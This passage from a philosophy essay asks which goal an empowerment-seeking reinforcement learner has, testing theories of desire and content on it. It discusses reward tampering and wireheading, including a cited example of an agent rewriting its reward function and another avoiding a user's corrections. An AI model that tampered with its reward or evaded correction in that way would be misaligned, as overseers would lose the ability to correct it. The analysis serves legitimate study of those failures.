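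In every row, the learner favours the room with the highest register value, so the learning rule alone could never produce a history in which control was selected over register value. The errors of an untrained decoder also support the view that the policy's function is to raise the register value, since control that the decoder fails to detect does nothing to preserve the policy that gained it. But these errors may not matter for long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the etiological theory on which only recent selection counts. On these versions, a penguin's flippers are not for flying, though its ancestors' wings were. Similarly, if the decoder becomes accurate and the learner continues to train, the later period may determine the policy's function.

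Selecting for control of the world over high register values requires a process other than the learning rule. Designers could train a hundred learners in the four rooms with the memory repaired and the model corrected, count how many kinds of part each one makes, and delete all but the best. They would delete the learners that had settled in the booth, even though those had higher register values. The survivors would be learners that happened never to find the booth, and their control of the world would explain why they still existed. But if they kept training and later found the booth, the learning rule would make them prefer it. They would then have been selected first for making parts and later for high register values, and a theory of function would need a rule for which history determines what they want.

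Buckner thinks this kind of difficulty is widespread, because reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how well features of a situation correlate with reward and punishment, and several features usually do so to some degree.

### The candidate that explains the others

Artiga proposes a way to choose among contents that a state's history leaves open. Like Millikan, he begins with the properties that help explain how the users of a state performed their function. For the dragonfly, these include being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious. He then asks which of these properties best explains why they occur together. One way to compare them is to count how many of the others each one helps explain. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, nutritious and winged, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. On this account, the dragonfly's state therefore represents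 a mosquito.

In the workshop with the lamp on, sensor control depends on world control, the estimate depends on both, and the register value depends on all three. World control therefore helps to explain the other three candidates, and Artiga's method seems to favour it.

There are reasons to doubt this result. Artiga compares explanations only to choose between properties of a single thing, and chooses between links in a causal chain by looking at what the users of the state need. If the learning rule is the user and needs only a number, that test rules out the other three candidates before any explanations are compared.

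The count can also favour something that isn't on the list. On the grid, being on the open floor explains why the agent can reach thirteen cells, why it can get thirteen readings, and why its estimate and register value are 3.70. If being on the open floor is a candidate, the count favours it because it explains all the others. The natural first answer, that the agent wants to be in the room, would then be back. An agent with a more varied history would have no single favourite place, but Artiga accepts that a dragonfly that eats several kinds of insect represents something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper". By the same reasoning, the agent would want to be on the open floor or in the lit workshop, and control would be ruled out for the same reason that food value was.

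Artiga claims that his conditions are sufficient for content, not that they are necessary, and says they might need to change for beliefs and desires. They probably do for desires, because looking for the best explanation leads back towards causes, while a desire is for a result. Some indeterminacy may therefore remain, though the philosopher Karl Bergman argues that this is acceptable in a teleosemantic theory.

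### A duplicate with no history

Suppose random errors in the memory of an unused computer happened to produce an exact duplicate of the trained learner. If connected to the grid, the duplicate would head for the open floor just as the original does. But nothing selected its policy for anything, so on an etiological theory the policy has no function and the duplicate wants none of the four things.

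Philosophers usually discuss a human version of this case called Swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult that emerges from a swamp by chance. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics tend to agree that physical replicas can have states with different contents. It adds that they usually aim to describe what content really is, as chemists describe water, and that people can recognize mental states without being experts on their nature. Defenders of teleosemantics may therefore put little weight on the intuition that the duplicate and the original must want the same thing.

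Butlin thinks that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do, so the duplicate would acquire a history and start to become an agent if it kept training. If someone switched off learning in both programs, the original would still be an agent because of its past, and the duplicate would never become one. Butlin reaches a similar conclusion about a network that learns to imitate a reinforcement learner by comparing its outputs with the learner's. The imitator has a history, but its training did not depend on where its moves led. Its function is to produce the same moves as the learner, and it has no goal of its own.

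Buckner avoids this dependence on the past by defining content in terms of future learning. On his theory, a representation is about whatever a learning system would tend to track better as it corrected its prediction errors. A duplicate that could learn from such errors might therefore have a model with content from the start. But the theory only covers how a system represents the world, so it doesn't explain what the duplicate would want.

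The same problem arises in cases less strange than Swampman. Two learners could end up with identical connection strengths after different kinds of training. One might have gained real control in a lit workshop, while the other got the same numbers in the same order from a faulty memory. On the etiological account, the learner from the workshop may want control, but the other wants a high register value. The two programs would be identical and would behave the same way in every test, so only a record of their training could distinguish them.

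## What functional-role theories say

On a functional-role theory, a state's content depends on the role it currently plays inside the system. A belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that the sight of wet pavements tends to produce and that leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. On this view, the learner from the lit workshop and its twin with the faulty memory must want the same thing.

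Suppose a programmer rewrites the planner so that it stores the negative of each estimate and moves to the cell with the *lowest* number. The open floor now scores −3.70 and the closed end of the corridor −1.58, and the agent moves exactly as before. The number has kept its role, so on a functional-role theory it has kept its content too. It is then hard to maintain that the planner ever wanted a high number for its own sake, since only a bookkeeping convention made high numbers the good ones. (Someone could still propose that it wants whichever number its program treats as best.)

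### Where the role stops

The planner's number has the role of turning predicted readings into a move, which it does by ranking places by how many different readings the agent could bring about. This favours sensor control as what the agent wants, since the estimate and the register value are only the means of ranking.

It is less clear that role can distinguish sensor control from world control, because this description includes nothing beyond the sensors. In the booth and the second workshop, the same buttons lead to the same readings, so the planner goes through the same internal states in both. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the general point in 1975 by imagining a planet just like Earth, except that its rivers contain a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. A woman on Earth and her double on the other planet could have thoughts with the same internal role, but only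 the thoughts of the woman on Earth would be about water.

Strictly, internal role doesn't even determine that the planner's states are about its readings. The planner's program would run unchanged if its thirteen inputs came from thirteen organ pipes instead of thirteen cells. Internal role determines only how many distinguishable items there are and which moves lead from one to another, and many different things could fit that pattern.

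*Two-factor* theories address this by adding causal links to the world. A state's internal role explains how it guides reasoning and action, while its causal links explain what it is about. On these theories, the readings in the second workshop are about machine parts, because parts cause them, and the readings in the booth are about images.

This rules out the organ pipes, but it brings back the distality problem, since the parts, the light from them and the signal in the camera cable all cause the reading. Peter Carruthers's account of pleasure in *Pleasure and Desire* suggests how to choose between these causal links. He holds that pleasures carry information about what is good for an animal's survival and reproduction, and that they can be correct or incorrect because this information explains their role in decisions and learning. By analogy, the link that matters for the estimate would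 be the one that explains why the estimate has its role. In an animal, evolution supplies that explanation. The planner's estimate has its role because programmers gave it one, so the explanation depends on their reasons, and the two-factor theory then relies on the same history as teleosemantics.

### Two planners

Role within the system can do more than separate readings from abstract numbers. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study when an agent can gain from interfering with the process that produces its reward. They draw the agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward.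 A path doesn't prove that the agent has such a goal, because the influence along it may be zero.

Let Θₜ stand for the reward function in the agent's memory at time t. An ordinary reward maximizer that chooses at time k tries to maximize

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where each later state Sₜ gets its score from whatever function is in memory at that time. The agent's actions can change those later functions, so a path runs from its actions, through the functions, to its reward. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call *current-RF optimization*, is to maximize

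$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

This scores every later state with the agent's current function. The agent can't influence Θₖ, because that function is already set when the agent chooses.

The same distinction applies to estimates of empowerment. Suppose a cupboard opens off the lit workshop. The cupboard has a single button, so control there is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Pressing the button replaces the agent's estimator with one that returns 10 for every place. Two planners both know what the button does and look two turns ahead.

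| Plan | Control in bits | Total using the present estimator | Total of predicted register values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the workshop | 3, then 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Press the button, then return to the workshop | 0, then 3 | 3 | 20 |

The *present-estimator planner* uses its current estimator to score the places it expects to be in, so it stays in the workshop. It may well predict that the register would read 10 after the button press, but it doesn't use that prediction in its scoring. The *register-predicting planner* adds up the numbers it expects to find in its register, so it presses the button. The planner on the grid is a present-estimator planner that looks only one move ahead.

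Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and two special tiles let the agent change the function. An ordinary maximizer sets the function to reward both and then collects everything. A current-RF agent that foresees how a correction would change its later choices avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A current-RF agent that plans as though its present function would govern all its later choices has no reason to avoid the user or use the tiles, so it ends up being corrected and collecting diamonds.

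After the button press, the estimator would score every place 10, so the present-estimator planner would move at random. If the planner takes this into account, it has a reason to protect its estimator, because the estimator helps it find control later. Otherwise it is indifferent to changes in the estimator. Either way, the planner gains nothing, judged by its present estimator, from making the estimator return higher numbers.

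These results rest on several assumptions, including that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the state of the world. An empowerment maximizer could easily violate the privacy assumption. If the cupboard had eight buttons that set the register to eight different values, and the agent's sensor displayed the register, the present estimator would count eight distinguishable readings, or 3 bits. The planner would then rate entering the cupboard as highly as staying in the workshop. It would do so because of the range of readings, and would rate the highest value no higher than the lowest.

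Everitt and colleagues analyse another design, in which the agent treats the right reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. An engineer could similarly build an empowerment maximizer that treats its real control as a fact its estimate might get wrong. If its model had missed a nearby wall, the agent would have a reason to check for the wall, even though finding it would lower the estimate. One would expect this behaviour from an agent that wanted control rather than a high estimate.

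### From readings to states of the world

A planner that scores places with its present estimator can still choose the booth, because the estimator works properly there and the screen gives it many readings to count. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with a reward function's input as a separate problem. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), one remedy they analyse is to define the agent's objective on its belief about the state of the world, not on its observation. An empowerment maximizer designed this way would count the different arrangements of parts that it believed it could produce, and the booth would score 0.

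The four rooms from earlier show what each design favours. The workshop is poorly lit, so it offers only 1 bit of sensor control, compared with 2 bits in the booth. This comparison assumes that each planner correctly predicts what would happen in every room. A planner needs a second, better model to predict that its own estimator will make a mistake.

| What the planner scores | Room it chooses | Candidate the design favours |
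|---|---|---|
| The predicted register value | Room where the register is overwritten | High register value |
| The predicted output of its estimator | Room the model gets wrong | High estimate |
| Its control over predicted readings | Booth | Sensor control |
| Its control over believed states of the workbench | Workshop | World control |

For a planner whose code we can inspect, this is a good reason to reject premise 3, the claim that no fact favours one candidate over the others. The planner on the grid belongs in the third row. Changing what its program scores would move it to another row, even if it kept making the same choices in ordinary rooms.

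The last row is less certain than the others. A belief about the workbench is also an internal state, and the planner would process it the same way if it were about pictures of a workbench instead. A functional-role theorist still needs the causal links of a two-factor theory to say that this planner wants control of the world. The causal diagrams don't provide those links, because Everitt and colleagues begin by specifying what each part stands for.

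### When the reward arrives too late

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad, Butlin considers a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output. When engineers train such a network by reinforcement without a model of its environment, the reward changes its connection strengths only after the network has processed an input and produced an action. The reward therefore makes no difference to how the network processed that input, and Butlin concludes that the network does not evaluate the input by receiving the reward.

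The learner's register affects nothing once training ends. So if a state's current role determines its content, the trained learner can't want a high register value.

History-based theories can give the opposite answer. Suppose a learner trained in the four rooms with all the faults in place and came to favour the room where a fault writes 99 to the register. Its designers then switch off learning and repair the memory. The learner still goes to that room, although the register now reads 0 there. On Dretske's theory, the learner is trying to get a high register value and failing, but on a functional-role theory, nothing in how it now works supports that description. Knowing all the facts about the program and its past would not settle the disagreement, which is about which of those facts matter.

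Reward does have a present role in other learners. Butlin mentions *algorithm distillation*, in which a network called a transformer can link rewards with earlier observations and actions, which affects what it does next. If the register's value is among the network's inputs, a functional-role theorist can again consider the register a candidate. Butlin also discusses the value network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network rates positions that might arise later, and its ratings influence the program's moves without any reward or learning during play. A learner with a similar network could rate places by their expected reward long after its register had stopped working.

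### Desire as reward, received or expected

Some philosophers identify desire with reward's role in learning, which makes the register more important. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defended the *reward theory of desire* in 2014. On this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that an animal's reward system tracks how much reward the animal receives and how much it expected. The difference is a learning signal, which makes the behaviour that led to the reward more or less likely in future. In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes the right step and his partner smiles. If the smile produces a positive learning signal, Juan wants her to smile, probably because he wants her approval.

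People keep their desires while they sleep, so Schroeder identifies a desire with a lasting feature of how the reward system is organized. Someone desires a thing if representing it would contribute to a reward signal. In the room with the memory fault, the 99 triggers learning, so the learner receives a reward in the technical sense. But it doesn't get anything it desires, because the fault writes the number without any contribution from the estimate or any other representation in the learner. In normal operation, the estimate does contribute to the reward, so the theory implies that the learner wants whatever the estimate represents. If the estimate represents sensor control, the learner wants sensor control.

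The reward theory therefore favours control where Dretske's theory favours the register, although both begin with learning. It also implies that the planner on the grid has no desires, since nothing triggers learning in it, and that the learner would lose its desires if its designers permanently removed the learning rule.

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. His main objection is that a desire for juice should explain why an animal goes to get juice, but the reward comes only once the animal has it. On Pober's revised theory, to desire something is to *expect*, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. He describes a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys got apple juice for pressing the left of two levers after a light blinked. In early trials, the learning signal came when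 the monkeys received the juice. Later it came when they saw the light and no longer when the juice arrived, because by then they had nothing left to learn.

Pober also gives two examples about food. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it too sweet. The reward theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and that Homer didn't want the chocolate bar. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge wanted frogs' legs only after she tried them. He acknowledges that Arpaly and Schroeder could explain both cases as false beliefs about what would satisfy some other desire, such as a desire for a certain taste.

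Before a learner first enters the workshop, it is like Marge, because the control available there would be rewarding but nothing it has encountered predicts that reward. On the revised theory, it doesn't yet want that control. If the machine seizes up after training, the learner is like Homer, because it expects 3 bits and gets none. Pober's theory allows that it wanted control in the workshop even though none was available.

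The revised theory has more trouble with the memory fault. After enough visits, the learner expects a reward of 99 in that room. But Pober requires a link in the system between a representation of the cue and a representation of what it predicts. The learner doesn't represent its register or the fault, only the reading it gets in the room, so the theory may have to count the learner as wanting to be in the room.

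Pober identifies a desire with a standing readiness to produce learning signals in response to cues. A learner that has finished training and can no longer learn may also lack this readiness, even though its stored expectations can still select its moves.

Arpaly and Schroeder object to any theory of this kind because expectations can be true or false, while desires cannot. Pober replies that desires involve representations, so they may also represent the world. The objection still has some force for the example agent. An expectation of 3 bits from a broken machine is a mistake, and the agent should correct it. If the expectation is also the desire, correcting the mistake removes the desire. But a person who learns that the shop has run out of coffee stops expecting coffee and may still want it just as much.

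### What the numbers refer to

Abel and Ho compare reward to *syntax*, the form of an expression rather than its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They propose that rewards get their meaning from preferences over behaviour, but allow that there may be other reasonable accounts of what goals represent. Two utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes, can mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. Measuring empowerment in nats instead of bits therefore wouldn't give the planner a new goal.

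The comparison counts against the idea that the agent wants a high register value, for much the same reason as the example of the planner that stores negative numbers. If the number is a symbol for a preference, wanting the number would be like wanting the word "coffee" rather than coffee. But the comparison doesn't show which of the other candidates the preference is for, and an agent could also have preferences about its own symbols. The register-predicting planner does, because it prefers the plan that leads to the larger number.

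Rewards also can't express every preference. Suppose an agent always passes two junctions, and its designers will accept any policy that turns the same way at both. Suppose also that the reward for each turn depends only on the junction and the direction. Left-left beats left-right only if a left turn at the second junction earns more than a right turn, but right-right beats right-left only if a right turn there earns more. No set of rewards can meet both conditions. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that every finite environment of a standard kind has some set of acceptable policies that rewards of this sort cannot express. If the designers want one of these sets, the numbers in the register can't mean it, whichever numbers the designers choose.

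Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, separates reward from desire more sharply. He considers agents that learn a model of the world and predict how much reward each part of it will bring, and he describes such an agent as having two parts. One, which he calls DEDRA, plans according to her desires. The other is a "demon" that edits those desires whenever the reward doesn't match them. The demon doesn't understand what the desires mean, so it makes whatever DEDRA is currently thinking about seem more or less desirable. Byrnes argues that the reward function is a thing in the world, while DEDRA's desires attach to concepts in her model. She will usually be trying to do something other than maximize the reward signal.

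Unlike the planner on the grid, DEDRA can't apply the real reward function to imagined situations and can learn only from the rewards she actually gets. This seems to make her a planner that predicts the register's value and therefore wants it to be high, but Byrnes gives reasons to doubt this. If the agent first learns that the open floor predicts high reward, the concept of the open floor becomes desirable. If it later learns that it has a register whose value predicts the same reward, nothing surprises the demon, so the demon leaves the agent's desires unchanged, and the agent knows about the register without wanting its value to be high.

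A register-predicting planner like the one that presses the button in the cupboard therefore has to do more than predict reward. It has to represent the register as something its actions could change, and its score has to depend on that representation. Byrnes thinks that agents may come to care about the reward signal to some extent, as one thing among several. For most of training, though, an agent like DEDRA might want to be in places like the open floor and the workshop. Functional role then supports an answer outside the four candidates, as it did for the learner that expects a 99.

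### Whether such an agent has desires

So far, we have assumed that the agent has something like a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some artificial systems do have desires. Their main examples are *language agents*, which combine a language model with stored records of observations, plans and goals. Researchers put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. The goal was a sentence in a file, and it had its role because the program's architecture passed it to the language model whenever the agent made plans.

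Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories. Some theories require an internal representation with the right causal powers, and the stored sentence can serve as one. Others require only that the agent tends to act in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on many of these theories simpler systems also have beliefs and desires, and the example agent might be one of them. They recognize exceptions. If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, a system that can't have conscious experiences has no desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as having beliefs and desires only if attributing them to it explains its behavior better than treating it as an artifact does. The planner on the grid may fail that test, since a few lines of code explain everything it does.

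*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which use a model to search ahead can act for reasons. But Butlin doesn't think representing a goal is enough for desire, according to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, which compare his later work with *AI Wellbeing*. He relies on the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. Radioman gets no pleasure from this and sees nothing good about it, and his urge to do it is unconnected to anything else he cares about. The urge leads to action, but it is odd to say that he wants the radios to be on.

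According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions. A desire must play a part in practical reasoning, a process that counts as successful only if it selects actions that serve the agent's objectives. The agent must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People do this when frustration leads them to give up one aim for another, or when they reflect on an aim and reject it. The agents in Smallville fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. Whether they meet the first depends on what their language models learned to do in training.

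The example agent does better on the first condition. Its planner compares the results of possible moves to choose one, which is at least a simple form of practical reasoning. The agent fails the second condition completely, because it ranks everything by one quantity, has no other aims to reconcile with it and can't come to value something else. In this respect it resembles Radioman. Butlin's paper *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) also distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, partly because experiments show that the two influence action differently. A fixed tendency to seek empowerment may be closer to a drive.

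*Desire homuncularism* instead requires that a mind's parts be the source of its goals, not just the means of pursuing them. A volunteer club meets this requirement because its goals change with its members, but a corporation doesn't, because it still aims at profit after replacing an employee. The planner fails this requirement too, since its programmers could replace its model or search method with a better one without changing its goal.

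One can object that Butlin's conditions describe typical human desires, not desires in general. A newborn baby seems to want milk before it has a set of aims to make coherent. Radioman is also an unusual case, because we compare his urge with the rest of a human life, and the planner has nothing else for its goal to be cut off from. But even if Butlin is right, the planner would still have a goal, and that goal could be control of the world, of its readings or of a number.

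The conditions for having a desire affect how definite its content can be. Someone who enjoys making machine parts may feel cheated if she discovers that she has only been changing pictures of them. She may stop pressing the buttons and look for a real workshop. These reactions are part of the role of her desire, and they help to show that she wanted to make parts. The planner has no such reactions. If it learned that the booth contained only a screen, its estimate for the booth would stay the same, because this would not change how many readings it could produce there.

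## What dispositional theories say

On dispositional theories, what an agent wants depends partly on what it would do in situations that never arise, so the four rooms matter even if the agent never enters them. This makes premise 2 false, and the argument for indeterminacy then depends on whether the agent's dispositions favour one candidate over the others.

### What ends the behaviour

A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, and then it rests. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell called such a series of movements a "behaviour-cycle" and held that the animal desires whatever result ends the cycle, even if it has no idea of that result. People often have a belief about what they want, but Russell thought that belief could be wrong. According to Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, psychoanalysis had persuaded Russell that what people do is a better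 guide to their desires than what they say they want.

Wittgenstein attacked this theory with the example of a punch in the stomach, which ends a person's desire for an apple although the person didn't want the punch. Griffin points out that Russell had used a similar argument in 1913 against William James's theory of knowledge. A man sets out to look for his dog in the next street and falls into a coal cellar, where the dog has fallen too. He has found the dog, but he hadn't known where it was. If the dog had been somewhere else, the fall would still have ended the search, and Russell's later theory would imply that the man had wanted to fall into the cellar.

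One could say instead that a desire is for whatever *tends* to end it, since punches rarely end a search for apples. Griffin replies that to count how often apple-seeking ends in a certain way, we must first decide which behaviour is apple-seeking, and the theory was supposed to determine that.

The planner's version of the punch is a button like the one in the cupboard, which replaces the estimator with one that returns 10 for every place. Normally, the planner climbs towards the open floor until the neighbouring cells all have the same estimate, then drifts at random. Baumann's *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* quotes a passage in which Russell allowed a cycle to end in activity that merely preserves the status quo, so the drifting can count as an end. But once someone presses the button, all cells have the same estimate, and the climb ends wherever the planner is, even at the closed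 end of the corridor.

A maximizer also doesn't fit Russell's general picture of desire well. Russell described basic desire as a push away from discomfort, not a pull towards an ideal. Hunger, for example, stops driving an animal once it has eaten enough. The planner has no such stopping point, and would leave the open floor for any cell within reach that offered more empowerment.

Baumann distinguishes what fulfils a desire from what makes it go away. Someone who wants a ham sandwich gets what she wanted when she eats one, even if she is still hungry or would have been more content with a cheese sandwich. Wittgenstein thought that a wish itself specifies what would fulfil it, whatever happens afterwards. The planner's formula is the closest thing it has to such a specification, and that formula is about the planner's readings.

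### What strengthens the behaviour

J. T. Whyte tried to repair Russell's theory by adding a condition about learning. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and gets some from the fridge. Getting the chocolate ends her desire and also makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has it. For the simplest desires, which Whyte calls basic, the content is the outcome that has both effects. A glass of sour milk, like the punch, can take away her appetite, but it won't encourage her to seek another when she is next hungry.

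The learner can't meet the first condition, because nothing it achieves makes its drive go away. A version of the theory for maximizers could drop that condition and compare amounts. The agent would want more of a quantity if getting more of it than expected would strengthen the behaviour that led there, and getting less than expected would weaken it. "Than expected" is needed because a rule such as Q-learning changes nothing when the reward matches the stored value. In an animal, food and water both reinforce behaviour, and the first condition helps to match food to hunger and water to thirst. The learner has at most one desire, so it doesn't need this matching.

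To apply the restated theory, imagine an engineer who changes one thing at a time. If she gives the workshop's machine new parts to make, but the camera can't distinguish them, the learner gains world control, but this doesn't strengthen its behaviour. If she improves the camera, but the decoder can't yet use the extra detail, the learner gains sensor control, which doesn't strengthen its behaviour either. An error that raises the estimate does strengthen the behaviour, because the program copies the estimate to the register. If she blocks the copying, raising the estimate no longer strengthens the behaviour, but writing a high number straight into the register still does. The restated theory therefore supports the answer that the learner wants a high register value.

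Dretske's learning-based theory gave the same answer, but it allowed that a learner might want control if its register value had risen only when it gained control. Whyte's theory rules out this exception because a memory fault *would* reinforce the learner's behaviour, even if no fault has ever occurred. Whyte's theory also implies that an accidental duplicate of the learner has the same desire as the original from the start, and that the planner has no basic desire because it doesn't learn.

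### Cherries and imitation cherries

Whyte saw that what reinforces someone's behaviour can differ from what she wants. Suppose a woman wants cherries, and a friend slips some into her handbag without her noticing. She now has what she wants, but this doesn't reinforce anything she did. Or suppose she wants to eat real cherries because she thinks they are healthier, and a stall sells her imitations that taste the same. Her desire goes away and she returns to the stall next time, although she never got what she wanted. The unseen parts in the workshop are like the cherries in the handbag, and the images in the booth are like the imitations.

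Whyte's answer was that a desire's content is what would end and reinforce it under normal conditions. He required that the outcome keep having both effects however much the person's perception improved. He couldn't define normal conditions as the usual ones, because a woman who wants a fruit might usually be fooled by imitations. With a fine enough palate, she would stop returning to the stall that sells them. On this account, she wants the fruit rather than its taste.

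Suppose better perception for the learner means both a camera that can distinguish more and an estimator that makes fewer mistakes. The table lists the register's value in each of the four rooms.

| Room | Present perception | Camera distinguishes all eight parts, estimator is accurate | Unlimited perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Booth with a screen | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Room the model gets wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |
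| Room where the register is overwritten | 99 | 99 | 99 |

With the moderate improvement in perception, the room with the dead buttons no longer attracts the agent, which counts against the view that the agent wants a high estimate. The workshop also moves ahead of the booth. Unlimited perception reverses these changes, because the camera can then register a flexing spring or a movement of the air. Pressing one dead button instead of another now makes a visible difference, and the first three rooms all give 3 bits.

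No improvement in the learner's perception fixes the memory fault. A better palate changes what reinforces the woman's behaviour, but the learning rule reads only the register, and a better camera doesn't change the 99 stored there. It is hard to see why repairing the memory should count as an improvement in perception unless we already assume that the learner doesn't want the number for its own sake.

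The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi raised this kind of objection against Whyte. She argued that the theory is circular because we have to assume something about what a person wants to decide what would improve their perception. The middle column of the table has this problem. It stops at a camera that can distinguish the parts because the parts seem to be what matters, but the dispute is about whether the agent wants to control the parts.

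Howard Nye and Meysam Shojaeenejad, writing in the journal Dialogue, think the circle is less obvious than Hattiangadi suggests, because Whyte could define an improvement simply as an ability to respond differently to more states of the world. But then the woman's present desire would depend partly on what she would do if she could perceive subatomic particles, which seems irrelevant to it. A finer palate might also change what she wants, so that she likes only cherries of a particular acidity, although many kinds would fulfil her present desire.

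### Inclinations towards inner states

Nye and Shojaeenejad drop the clause about perception and change what the basic desires are for. They argue that a desire to possess cherries isn't basic, because it goes away when one believes one has them. On their view, the basic motives are the urges in states such as itches, hunger and thirst. They call these urges "sensory inclinations", and the urges are for the agent's own internal states. A baby or a vole can have an inclination to experience a cherry-like taste. The taste ends the inclination and reinforces whatever led to the taste, even if the baby has no beliefs about cherries or tastes. This solves the problem of Whyte's two cases, because cherries in a handbag produce no taste and imitation cherries produce the cherry-like taste.

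This proposal favours a near content for the learner. The number in the register is an internal state, and it reinforces the learner's behaviour with no belief in between. Nye and Shojaeenejad are thinking of creatures that have experiences, and the learner may have none, but their definition requires only an internal state that ends the inclination and reinforces the behaviour. If we again drop the requirement that the state end the inclination, a high register value qualifies.

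Dispositional theories allow that people can want more than inner states. They start from an agent's inclinations and define its simplest representations by the conditions under which acting on them would fulfil those inclinations. They then define further desires by what these representations would lead the agent to bring about, and build higher levels in the same way. An agent comes to care whether its cherries are real only at a higher level, once it can represent what causes its experiences. The learner never reaches that level, because it doesn't represent whether a machine or a screen produced a reading.

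Whyte also planned to start from basic desires, but Chandler argues that Whyte's method can't work. Some desires, such as a desire to be cremated, can't be basic, because the person is dead by the time they are fulfilled, so fulfilment can't end them. Whyte therefore meant to work out the contents of beliefs from those of basic desires, and then the contents of the remaining desires from those of beliefs. But he defines a belief's truth condition as whatever would ensure the fulfilment of *any* desire that combines with the belief to cause an action, including desires that aren't basic.

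Suppose someone's belief about a stove combines with a basic desire for warmth and a non-basic desire to destroy a letter. Her desire for warmth doesn't show whether she believes the stove is burning or only that it is hot. Her desire to destroy the letter would help settle this, but that desire has no content until the belief does. If the belief instead combined only with the desire for warmth, knowing the belief's content wouldn't help determine the content of any other desire.

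Nye and Shojaeenejad avoid the need for the letter by defining the simplest representations through the inclinations alone. As a result, these representations have coarse contents. Nye and Shojaeenejad accept that if someone connected a person's brain to a program that responded to its commands exactly as her body and surroundings had, features of the program would make her simplest representations correct or incorrect. Chandler's objection doesn't directly affect the example agent, which has no second desire to explain. But if its one desire is for a high register value, these theories give no way to derive a desire for control of the world from it.

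### What the agent would bring about

Another dispositional theory does not involve reinforcement, so it can apply to the planner. In 1927, the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that has learned to avoid a kind of caterpillar. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes his suggestion that the chicken's behaviour could count as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because the behaviour is useful if and only if they are. Robert Stalnaker extended the idea to desire in 1984. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

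*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives an example that shows why the clause about true beliefs matters. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He wanted dry hair, because that is what his action would have produced if his belief had been true.

The planner seems to make the same kind of mistake when it chooses the room that its model gets wrong. If the model were right, each of the eight buttons would produce a different reading, and entering the room would give the planner 3 bits of control over its sensor. The theory can therefore count the planner as wanting control even though it chooses a room where it has none.

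If the model were right, entering would also bring about a high estimate and a high register value. Chandler notes that when people act on true beliefs, they at least occasionally bring about much that they don't care about. To narrow down what the planner wants, we would have to compare many of its choices and look for what their expected results have in common.

Applying the theory also requires knowing what the agent believes. An agent that wants control but has a false belief about how much it has would enter the room with the dead buttons, and so would one that wants a high estimate and has a true belief about its estimator. Stalnaker similarly defined belief in terms of desire, as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. One can change the desire and the belief together without changing the choice, as in the non-identifiability results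 for reward functions.

Nanay also questions whether true beliefs ensure success. He might know that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard, yet fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte replied that people also act on a belief that nothing stands in their way. Nanay answers that people who act need only *lack* a belief in an obstacle, which isn't the same as believing that there is none. If we stipulate a belief whose truth would guarantee success, the claim that true beliefs lead to success becomes trivial. The planner is a clear case of merely lacking a belief, since its model may correctly describe what every button does but contain nothing about a power cut that would stop the machine. Stalnaker's "tend to" allows for some bad luck, but we then need to know which failures are bad luck and which show that the agent wanted something else.

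### Paying to check

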